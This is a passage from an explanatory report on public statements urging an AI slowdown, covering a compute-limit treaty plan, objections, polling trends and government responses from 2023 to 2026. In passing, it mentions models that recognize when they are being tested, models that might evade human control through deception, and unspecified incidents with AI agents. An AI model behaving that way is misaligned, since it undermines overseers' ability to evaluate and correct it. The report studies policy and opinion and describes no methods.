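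5. The coalition prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
6. Members ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.
7. The coalition withholds chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside the agreement. It responds to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with stronger measures if necessary.

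These limits are far stricter than the pause letter's. Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

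Some arithmetic helps explain the 16-chip rule. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the prohibited level. A small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit but could not reach the upper one in a reasonable time.

This protection would disappear if algorithms kept improving. After three years of threefold annual gains, the same 16 chips could do in under two months what would have taken four years at the start. Progress can also come in sudden steps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited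 work, few enough for members to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. They would exempt specialized AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

The plan is less specific about force. If sanctions failed, countries could turn to "other means at their disposal", which might include anything from sabotage to bombing. Yudkowsky wanted supporters of a treaty to be honest about the violence it might involve, and this phrase does not meet that standard.

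Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but anyone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

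The restrictions might last for decades. Before lifting them, the coalition might require safety researchers to show years of success at solving control problems and to agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. It might also require protections against misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. These conditions are more precise than "broad scientific consensus", but the council would still have to decide when researchers had met them.

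The plan's supporters admit that it would deprive people of useful AI, end the American lead and hurt financial markets, and that no government is ready to adopt it. They suggest starting with transparency between countries. They also admit that members might cheat, and that if the United States and China made an agreement without worldwide enforcement, someone else would catch up in only a couple of years.

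### Objections to any slowdown

Better drafting could have removed several complaints about the pause letter, including those about its six-month length and its use of GPT-4 as a benchmark, but not the risk of cheating, the need for someone to catch it, or the drawbacks of delay.

Brookings was concerned that a government moratorium would delay advances in medicine, education and access to legal advice. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have blocked progress in most other technologies too. Scher and colleagues' plan is closer to limiting the size of power stations, since it leaves existing and specialized AI in use, but such a limit in 1880 would still have held back a great deal of progress.

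Belrose thought a pause would also hold back safety research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced mostly theory, much of which she considered useless or misleading. Her argument is stronger now that models can recognize when they are being tested. But when the letter appeared, researchers still had at least six months of work to do on GPT-4.

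Other people supported a universal pause but had doubts about a partial one. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the world would pause at once if the decision were his, but he was less sure about a pause that only some developers observed. His position makes feasibility central, because a pause that could reduce the danger if everyone joined might otherwise only change who was in the lead.

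The 2026 Pacing statement avoided many of these objections by asking only for the tools to slow AI development later. But Scher and colleagues argue that a later slowdown may come too late, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which would require more intrusive monitoring. AI already does some of that work, so governments may face this problem before the tools are ready.

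## Whether the statements changed public opinion

A moratorium or a treaty would be easier to adopt if voters wanted one, and organizers often cite polls to show that they do. But a poll in which most people agree with a statement doesn't show that the statement changed their minds, because they may have agreed before anyone wrote it. Pollsters can only tell whether opinion moved by asking the same question before and after. Even if it did move, the cause might have been a new chatbot or a wave of layoffs. The most reliable way to rule that out is an experiment in which only some people see the warning.

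### Agreement in 2023

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research non-profit, asked 2,444 American adults about the pause letter's proposal. It estimated that 51 percent of the public would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 percent would oppose one. The polling company YouGov had found higher support, 58 to 61 percent, across three versions of a similar question. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas Rethink Priorities referred only to "some" and added that others disagreed.

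The gap between Rethink Priorities' and YouGov's results on support for a pause may come from how the two organizations found and weighted their respondents. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap, but 60 percent of YouGov's respondents supported a pause even when the question included a statement of opposition.

On 2 and 3 June, days after the extinction statement appeared, Rethink Priorities (2023) showed it to another 2,407 adults. The organization estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. People who agreed with the statement could therefore have had very different dangers in mind, as its signatories did.

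Rethink Priorities later sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. Many thought other threats were more pressing. Another 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 percent expected people to keep AI under control.

People could agree with the warnings without thinking much about the danger. In the April poll, 72 percent worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent picked nuclear war.

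### The polls published with later statements

The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the Superintelligence Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 percent that the institute reported into 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 percent who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The interviews ended more than two weeks before the statement's launch, so the statement cannot have produced these answers.

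The institute also reported that only 5 percent supported the status quo, but its own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives this as the share who wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 16 percent as "bought in" to superhuman AI, because it also counts people who would leave development to normal business processes. A further 16 percent were ambiguous. In the press release by Hardin, Max Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That counts nearly all of these people as opponents, along with those who were unsure.

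Respondents first read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", so it was not one-sided, but many respondents were judging an idea they had just learned about. Two thirds called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, not much more than the 61 to 66 percent who said the same of each of the other five risks listed.

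Respondents could also support several policies at once. Just under two thirds backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but more backed regulating AI like software. Many must have backed both, which makes the support for a pause look less firm.

*AI Principles* (2026), the poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, came closer to measuring support for the Superintelligence Statement itself. It covered 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. One question repeated the statement almost word for word, and 69 percent agreed, 45 percent of them strongly. Only 9 percent disagreed, but 24 percent were unsure, compared with 14 percent who were unsure whether powerful AI needs an off-switch.

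Before reaching that question, respondents had chosen between six pairs of opposing paragraphs. The last pair contrasted AI that serves people, with protection for children, families and privacy, with fast progress, narrow liability and markets that "decide what works". Eighty percent chose the first and 10 percent the second. The choice was lopsided because few people will oppose protecting children, and respondents could not choose human control of AI without also choosing to hold companies accountable for harm.

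The rise from 64 to 69 percent between these polls is not evidence of a trend, because one sampled adults and the other likely voters, and the questions were different.

### Polls without a campaigning sponsor

Other pollsters have also found the public wary of AI. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 75 percent of adult citizens wanted more regulation of AI, close to the 73 percent who backed heavily regulated development in the institute's poll. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57 percent said that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits (Washington Times, 2026).

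Public support for slowing AI down seems to depend little on who sponsors the poll. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reports that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down in an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates regulation. In a March 2026 poll by the research company Ipsos, 66 percent agreed with a similar statement, according to a collection of polls compiled by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026). In the same poll, 76 percent felt that people need to keep up with AI's advance.

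None of these questions is about a ban on superintelligence, so they cannot confirm the institute's 64 percent figure. They do support its finding that Americans are uneasy about AI and want regulation.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the 27 percent may not have meant their answer very seriously, and others may have meant it but seen nothing a politician could do about the risk.

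### How large a change a poll can detect

If half the public holds a view, two polls of 1,000 people cannot reliably distinguish a change of less than about 4.4 percentage points from chance differences between the samples. Each poll has a standard error of the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.6 points. The difference between the two polls has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. Multiplying that by 1.96, the usual factor for 95 percent confidence, gives 4.4 points.

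That figure is optimistic, because a real change of exactly 4.4 points would pass the test only half the time. To pass 80 percent of the time, the change would have to be about 6.3 points. Weighting a sample to match the population also makes its results less precise. YouGov's poll of 1,099 people in spring 2026 had a margin of error of 3.8 points, compared with about 3 without weighting, so the difference between two polls like it would have to be about 5.4 points to pass the test.

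### Concern about extinction since 2023

Long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data. The series that best fits the statements is from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question five days after the pause letter came out. Most later polls were much smaller, including one of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs.

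| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Central statement since the previous poll | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | First poll, just after the pause letter | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Extinction statement | YouGov (2023) |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | None | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | None | YouGov (2025) |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | None | YouGov |
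| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | Superintelligence Statement | YouGov |

Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after the first poll, even though the extinction statement came out during that time. It then rose by six points in about three months of 2025, with no central statement to explain the rise. Between the polls before and after the Superintelligence Statement, it rose by two points, well within the margin of error.

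The polls differ in ways that might explain part of the fall. The early ones sampled adults, while the last two sampled only adult citizens. YouGov also noted that its first extinction question came after two others, which could have affected the answers. Even so, if the 2023 statements raised concern about extinction, the increase had probably faded by the end of 2024.

The series also began too late to show what people thought before the pause letter. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists an early survey in which 44 percent were worried about AI as an existential threat. Monmouth University found 55 percent worried in January 2023, two months before the letter. The wording differed from YouGov's, but many Americans were evidently willing to say they were worried before any of the three statements was published.

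Answers to this kind of question are not very precise. In another poll, YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should have been concerned as in the polls about AI, but fewer were, at 41 percent. Many respondents seem to be expressing a general unease.

### The jump in 2023

Opinion changed most between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports six years of answers to a Pew Research Center question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

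Pew asked the question in December 2022 and again in summer 2023, and the 14-point rise in concern coincides with both 2023 statements. It also coincides with the months when millions of people first tried ChatGPT. The question is about AI in daily life, so someone could be concerned because a child uses a chatbot for homework, without having heard of either statement.

YouGov asks Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported that the share choosing robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent soon after the extinction statement. No other cause gained over the last fifteen months of that period. This is the best sign that people had begun to connect AI with extinction in particular, and the statements are a plausible reason, since they led to headlines making that connection. But other causes could have contributed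 over fifteen months, and YouGov also mentioned the rise of ChatGPT. Britons were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetime.

The narrowest test comes from Rethink Priorities, which asked the same question about daily worry in April and June 2023, before and after the extinction statement. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24 percent. Rethink Priorities estimated that a random person from the June population had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50 percent would mean no change. There could easily have been no real difference. The June interviews took place within four days of the statement's release, so a large immediate effect on general worry should have been visible.

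### Changes since 2025

Concern about AI has grown again since early 2025, but the increase measured by YouGov came before the Superintelligence Statement. The share of Americans who said AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, four months before the statement, and was 46 percent in spring 2026. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes was 63 percent in both June 2025 and spring 2026.

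Quinnipiac University found a larger change. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Judging by YouGov's figures, part of that rise may have come before the summer of 2025.

Expected job losses are the most likely explanation for the rest. In Quinnipiac University's trend tables (2026), the share of respondents expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent over the same period. In YouGov's polls, the share of employed Americans expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry rose from 31 percent in June 2025 to 41 percent in spring 2026, while concern about extinction barely moved.

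Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar dip and recovery in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The share changed most among people under 30, rising from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Pew also found in 2026 that, for the first time, a majority of this age group was more concerned than excited about AI. Young adults are starting careers that AI may disrupt, which is a simpler explanation for their growing concern than the open letters.

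Yahoo and YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, immediately after the Superintelligence Statement. Android Central (2025) reported that 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Without an earlier poll that used the same wording, this result cannot show whether the statement persuaded anyone.

These series also cannot show whether the Pacing statement of 28 July 2026 changed public opinion. Pew's 2026 interviews ended on 28 June. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults that ran from 5 July to 1 August, so only its last few days came after the statement's release. Any change in polls from the autumn could also reflect many other events, including Jacob Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training.

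| Statement | Closest readings before and after | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pew: 38% to 52% more concerned than excited | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Yudkowsky's essay in Time |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Rethink Priorities: 27% to 24% not worried at all | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, Sam Altman's Senate testimony |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | YouGov: 43% to 45% concerned about extinction | Fear for jobs, spending on data centres, new models |
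| Pacing statement, July 2026 | None in these series | The attack on Hugging Face, the economists' letter about jobs |

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Experiments avoid the problem of rival causes by randomly assigning who sees a warning. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading a few headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. Such warnings can therefore raise concern, at least for a few minutes, but the participants were not reacting to a list of famous signatories.

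*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper, compared messages about AI in a test with 1,063 respondents. Extinction was the least effective theme for mobilizing people in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential. Organizers might therefore do better with a subject other than extinction, although the result does not show whether Hinton's name would make a message about extinction more convincing.

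Mentioning the signatories may have had little effect on support for a pause. YouGov worded the pause question in three ways, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, and support varied by only three points. Names might still matter more to people who know who the signatories are. In the institute's 2025 poll, university AI researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one in five people trusted nobody.

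Researchers could measure the effect of the signatures by showing one group the 22-word sentence alone, a second group the sentence with its best-known signatories, and a third group the sentence, those names and Yann LeCun's objections. The third group matters because newspapers usually quoted critics too. The researchers would need to question everyone again some weeks later.

### Lessons from climate change

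Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind on climate change. Typically, some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, while others read something unrelated. In "The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief" (2015), van der Linden and colleagues proposed that people who read the message first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, then become more convinced and more worried themselves, and finally become more willing to support action.

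Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement much more than their own beliefs. In "Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science" (2022), van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations but shifted their own beliefs by only about 0.12. "A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change" (2024) found slight increases in belief and worry and no direct increase in support for public action.

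Any effect of the statements on public opinion may be short-lived. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) gave people real news articles about climate science and questioned them several times afterwards. The articles made readers' beliefs more accurate at first, but the improvement soon faded, and sceptical opinion articles could undo it.

If a warning about AI had the same effect, polls would probably miss it. Suppose 45 percent of adults are concerned about extinction and a statement shifts everyone who reads about it by 0.12 standard deviations. About 50 percent of those readers would then be concerned. If a third of adults read about it, the national figure would rise by about 1.6 points. Two polls would need around 7,500 respondents each to detect that change, and most of YouGov's polls had fewer than 2,000. The flat results are good evidence against a large, lasting effect but cannot rule out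 a small one.

The comparison with climate change has limits. Nearly all climate scientists agree with what the climate message says, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about extinction, and a list of signatories does not show what share of them signed. Climate change is also already happening and can be measured, while a warning of extinction is a forecast. Political loyalties have mattered less for AI so far, with about 3 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans naming it as the most likely cause of extinction in April 2023. This could make people easier to persuade.

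Climate messages work partly because people underestimate how many scientists agree, but Americans do not seem to underestimate one another's fear of AI. In the April 2023 poll, 9 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, while respondents guessed on average that 18 percent of the population thought so. The organizers hoped to reveal hidden concern, which may have made sense for experts who were afraid to speak, but these answers give little sign that the public was also hiding its concern.

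Accurately telling people what experts think could even make some of them less worried. In June 2023, the median American put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15 percent. The median AI researcher surveyed that autumn put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5 percent, though the questions were not identical.

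## Whether governments acted on the statements

Several leaders have quoted the statements about AI, and a few officials have borrowed their language, but nobody has shown that any of the statements led a government to pass a law or issue an order.

A politician who quotes an open letter may have changed course because of it, or may only have found a useful quotation for a decision already made. Process tracing is a method for telling the difference. A researcher takes a causal claim about one event, works out what traces each stage of the supposed chain would leave, and looks for them. An open letter can influence a government in four steps, each harder to prove than the one before:

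1. Mention: officials refer to the statement.
2. Agenda: they give its subject a place in a hearing, summit or negotiation.
3. Text: its ideas or wording enter an official document.
4. Necessity: the resulting rule would not exist without the statement.

A policy that predates a statement cannot be its result. An unusual phrase from a statement that reappears in an official text is a useful clue that the statement had some influence. Showing that the policy would not have been adopted without the statement usually requires early drafts or candid testimony from the people who wrote the policy.

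A leader's mention of a statement is weak evidence for the later steps. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the statement changed the leader's mind. The leader might be 80 percent likely to quote it if it did, and 50 percent likely if they had already decided and thought it sounded good. A quotation would then raise the chance that the statement changed the leader's mind from 20 percent to only about 29 percent.

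| Statement | Official response | Furthest step with good evidence | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Letter by members of the European Parliament, April 2023 | Mention | ChatGPT; existing work on the AI Act |
| Pause letter | US Senate hearing, May 2023 | Mention | ChatGPT |
| Extinction statement | Von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | Mention | The AI Act was already under negotiation |
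| Both 2023 texts | US executive order, October 2023 | None | ChatGPT; earlier federal work on AI |
| Extinction statement | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Agenda, probably | Private meetings with AI executives |
| Superintelligence Statement | Bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | None, though the demand is similar | Agent incidents; warnings by individuals |
| Pacing statement | Joint statement of state legislators, September 2026 | Text, in a document that binds nobody | Agent incidents |
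| Pacing statement | Von der Leyen's speech, September 2026 | Agenda, indirectly | Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown |
| Scientists' letter of October 2026 | Canada's proposed international board | None | The proposal is older than the letter |

### The European Parliament's reply to the pause letter

Twelve members of the European Parliament gave the pause letter an unusually direct answer in *A call to action on very powerful AI*, which they published on 17 April 2023, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023). All twelve were helping to write Parliament's version of the EU's AI Act, and two of them, Brando Benifei and Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache, led that work.

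Members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act "took note" of the pause letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with its core message, which they took to be that powerful AI needed political attention, but they did not endorse its central request, a six-month halt. They promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, which companies can adapt to many different tasks. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit.

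The AI Act did end up with such rules, but the pause letter does not seem to have been the main reason. The members said they had reconsidered their work because powerful AI that anyone could use had arrived and had improved rapidly over the past year. They mentioned the pause letter only after that. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and the member states' version already had provisions on general-purpose AI by December 2022, more than three months before the letter. The Future of Life Institute had itself been lobbying for such provisions since 2021.

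The final Act, from 2024, places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. The institute had suggested computation as the measure for its pause, but that measure was also obvious to anyone who followed AI research. The duties include testing, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents, but none of them requires a developer to stop training. The Act's preamble mentions losing control of AI and models that copy themselves, concerns shared by the people who wrote the letter. Without the drafting history, nobody can tell whether those passages came from the letter, the institute's lobbyists or other experts.

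Despite the public attention to AI, France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace the EU AI Act's planned binding duties for foundation models with voluntary codes of conduct, and the negotiators had to find a compromise. The pause letter may have strengthened the side that wanted binding rules, but ChatGPT's release had too.

### Washington in 2023

A US Senate subcommittee discussed the pause letter at a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman testified alongside Gary Marcus, who had signed it. Altman thought the letter took the wrong approach, though he said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, doubted that the rest of the world would pause. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the subcommittee in July. In December the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed forum for senators with "Guarding Against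 Doomsday Scenarios" in its title.

Extinction was on the Senate's agenda by the end of the year, and the statements probably made it easier for senators to raise a subject that many had considered science fiction. But the witnesses Bengio and Russell were eminent enough to be invited without any open letter, and their testimony could have had the same effect. Congress did not pass a law on the subject.

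The White House was already addressing AI risks before the extinction statement appeared. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in early May. TRT World's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about artificial intelligence risks* attributes governments' new interest to ChatGPT, which Biden had tried, and to fears about jobs, deception and disinformation, and does not include extinction among those fears.

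Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and to share the results of safety tests. The order covered models that might evade human control through deception, a concern the statements had also raised. But researchers had been writing about such deception for years, and the order does not mention either statement or use the word "extinction". Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had also grown more worried about AI because of a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain.

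Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Joe Biden signed it.

### Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley summit

The case that the extinction statement influenced a government is strongest in Britain. Two months before it appeared, the government promised a "pro-innovation" approach, which *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) called "keenly light touch". When the statement came out, Sunak, then prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reports that he appeared that day to accept the statement's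 comparison of AI with those risks, while trying to avoid "scaremongering".

He quoted the sentence almost in full on 26 October, a week before the summit. He said that some experts thought extinction would never happen, and that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over it yet (Jersey Evening Post (2023)). But he also said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of AI's biggest developers were warning of such risks. He then announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test companies' models for the government.

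That is as close as any head of government has come to saying that the warnings were a reason for a policy. But it does not show that the published statement was necessary. Sunak had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei in person on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and they could have persuaded him privately of everything they later signed. *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023) describes them discussing safety measures and international cooperation, though a reader pointed out that the phrase in the title was not a quotation from Sunak.

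Other evidence suggests that Sunak was already changing course. In April the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which later became the institute. Eight days is very little time to conceive a global summit and win American support for it. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the world in science and technology, and a summit served that ambition whether or not he feared extinction.

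Britain would probably have held some kind of AI summit anyway, but the extinction statement probably helped make the most extreme risks its main subject. A summit about ChatGPT alone would more likely have dealt with jobs, copyright and disinformation. A researcher would need the government's plans from before 30 May to confirm this.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, but does not mention extinction. Officials could have taken the word "catastrophic" from many places, so its use is weak evidence that the statement shaped the declaration.

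Bengio, Marcus and others had sent the summit a much more specific request two days earlier. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) reports that they wanted a working group to draft a treaty with three main parts:

- worldwide limits on the computation that anyone may use to train a model
- a large joint laboratory for AI safety, modelled on the physics centre CERN
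- a commission to check that countries comply, like the International Atomic Energy Agency

None of these is in the declaration. The letter came too late to show whether governments would act on such requests, because diplomats must have agreed on nearly all the wording by then. Sunak had also just said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The extinction statement suited him better, since he could quote it, set up an institute to test models and still decline to restrict anyone.

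Governments then paid less attention to the subject. At the summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told other governments that worrying about safety would not win the future, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration. Both countries had new leaders by then, while the experts' views had hardly changed, so the earlier attention had depended a good deal on who was in office.

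### Von der Leyen's two speeches

Von der Leyen quoted the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate research, and offered start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers. The AI Act was already in its final negotiations, so the quotation mainly supported a law that the Commission had proposed two years earlier.

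She returned to the subject three years later, on 16 September 2026, seven weeks after employees published the Pacing statement. According to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), she told Parliament that it was time "to pace the frontier" and promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts. Her phrase is close to the statement's title, but she credited "CEOs of the most advanced companies", and Amodei had called for a slower pace days earlier. He had signed the Pacing statement in July, so the employees may have influenced her through him. She also referred to the recent incidents with AI agents.

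In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) had already accused the Commission of taking its ideas about AI from American technology executives. They were objecting to von der Leyen's optimistic claims about superintelligence, which more than 200 scientists and scholars had asked her to retract. Her 2026 speech was about danger, but she again gave the executives' opinion as her reason. If executives persuade her, one chief executive's signature on a statement may influence her more than the signatures of a thousand employees.

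Other officials in Brussels pointed to existing law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called losing control of AI one of the most serious security risks and cited the AI Act as the safeguard (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). When journalists asked in September about a slowdown, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said companies had a legal duty to prove their services were safe. He did not know whether Anthropic had contacted the Commission about its proposal, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

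Signatories now get a hearing from top political leaders. Geoffrey Hinton joined European leaders at a summit in Dublin in November 2026, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, also joined them, and the leaders discussed how to build up Europe's AI industry and develop the technology responsibly.

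### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that it would do three things:

- prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause advanced AI until federal safety regulations are in place
- create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology

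The Future of Life Institute had demanded this prohibition eleven months earlier in the Superintelligence Statement. The statement did not assign anyone to judge AI systems, a job the bill would give to the agency. The bill's temporary pause is closer to the pause letter than to the statement.

Similar demands do not prove influence, because other groups had wanted a ban for years. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also introduced a bill on federal testing of advanced AI, including tests for loss of control, about three weeks before the Superintelligence Statement. Sanders cited Hinton, a prominent signatory, when explaining why he wanted a ban, but he could have heard Hinton's warnings in any of dozens of interviews.

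Calls for the ban increased after the November elections. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to do the same. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not proposed that Meta slow down or that the government force it to.

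The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the old one passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The election gives supporters a better chance of getting hearings, but a ban is unlikely to become law while Trump is president and opposes binding rules.

### The state legislators

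The joint statement of 3 September 2026 is the clearest case of officials adopting the language of an AI statement. Its five signatories are the lead sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California. In the text published by the New York State Assembly, they say that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development" are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They ask all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent verification, and to set it up immediately. The phrase most likely comes from the employees' text of five weeks earlier, since Amodei had not yet made his own call for pacing.

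The employees had asked for government help, but the legislators asked the companies to move first because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. The legislators also said their framework should not replace government action. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would apply the same rules to everyone and verify that a slowdown was happening.

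Their framework is more urgent than what the employees wanted and includes verification, but no government would back it. Competing companies that jointly limit what they develop also risk breaking federal antitrust law, and a statement from five state legislators would not protect them.

### The Trump administration and China

The employees had made their request to an administration that dislikes mandatory rules. Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. According to TVW, he chose a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no federal law specifically governs these models.

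On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, including internal controls and outside auditors. The accord came two months after the Pacing statement and has no formal means of enforcement. It does not match the employees' request for international tools that could slow AI development, since an auditor checks how one company manages its risks. The accord is more likely a response to the agent incidents and Amodei's appeal, which were more recent and had attracted enormous attention, than to the statement.

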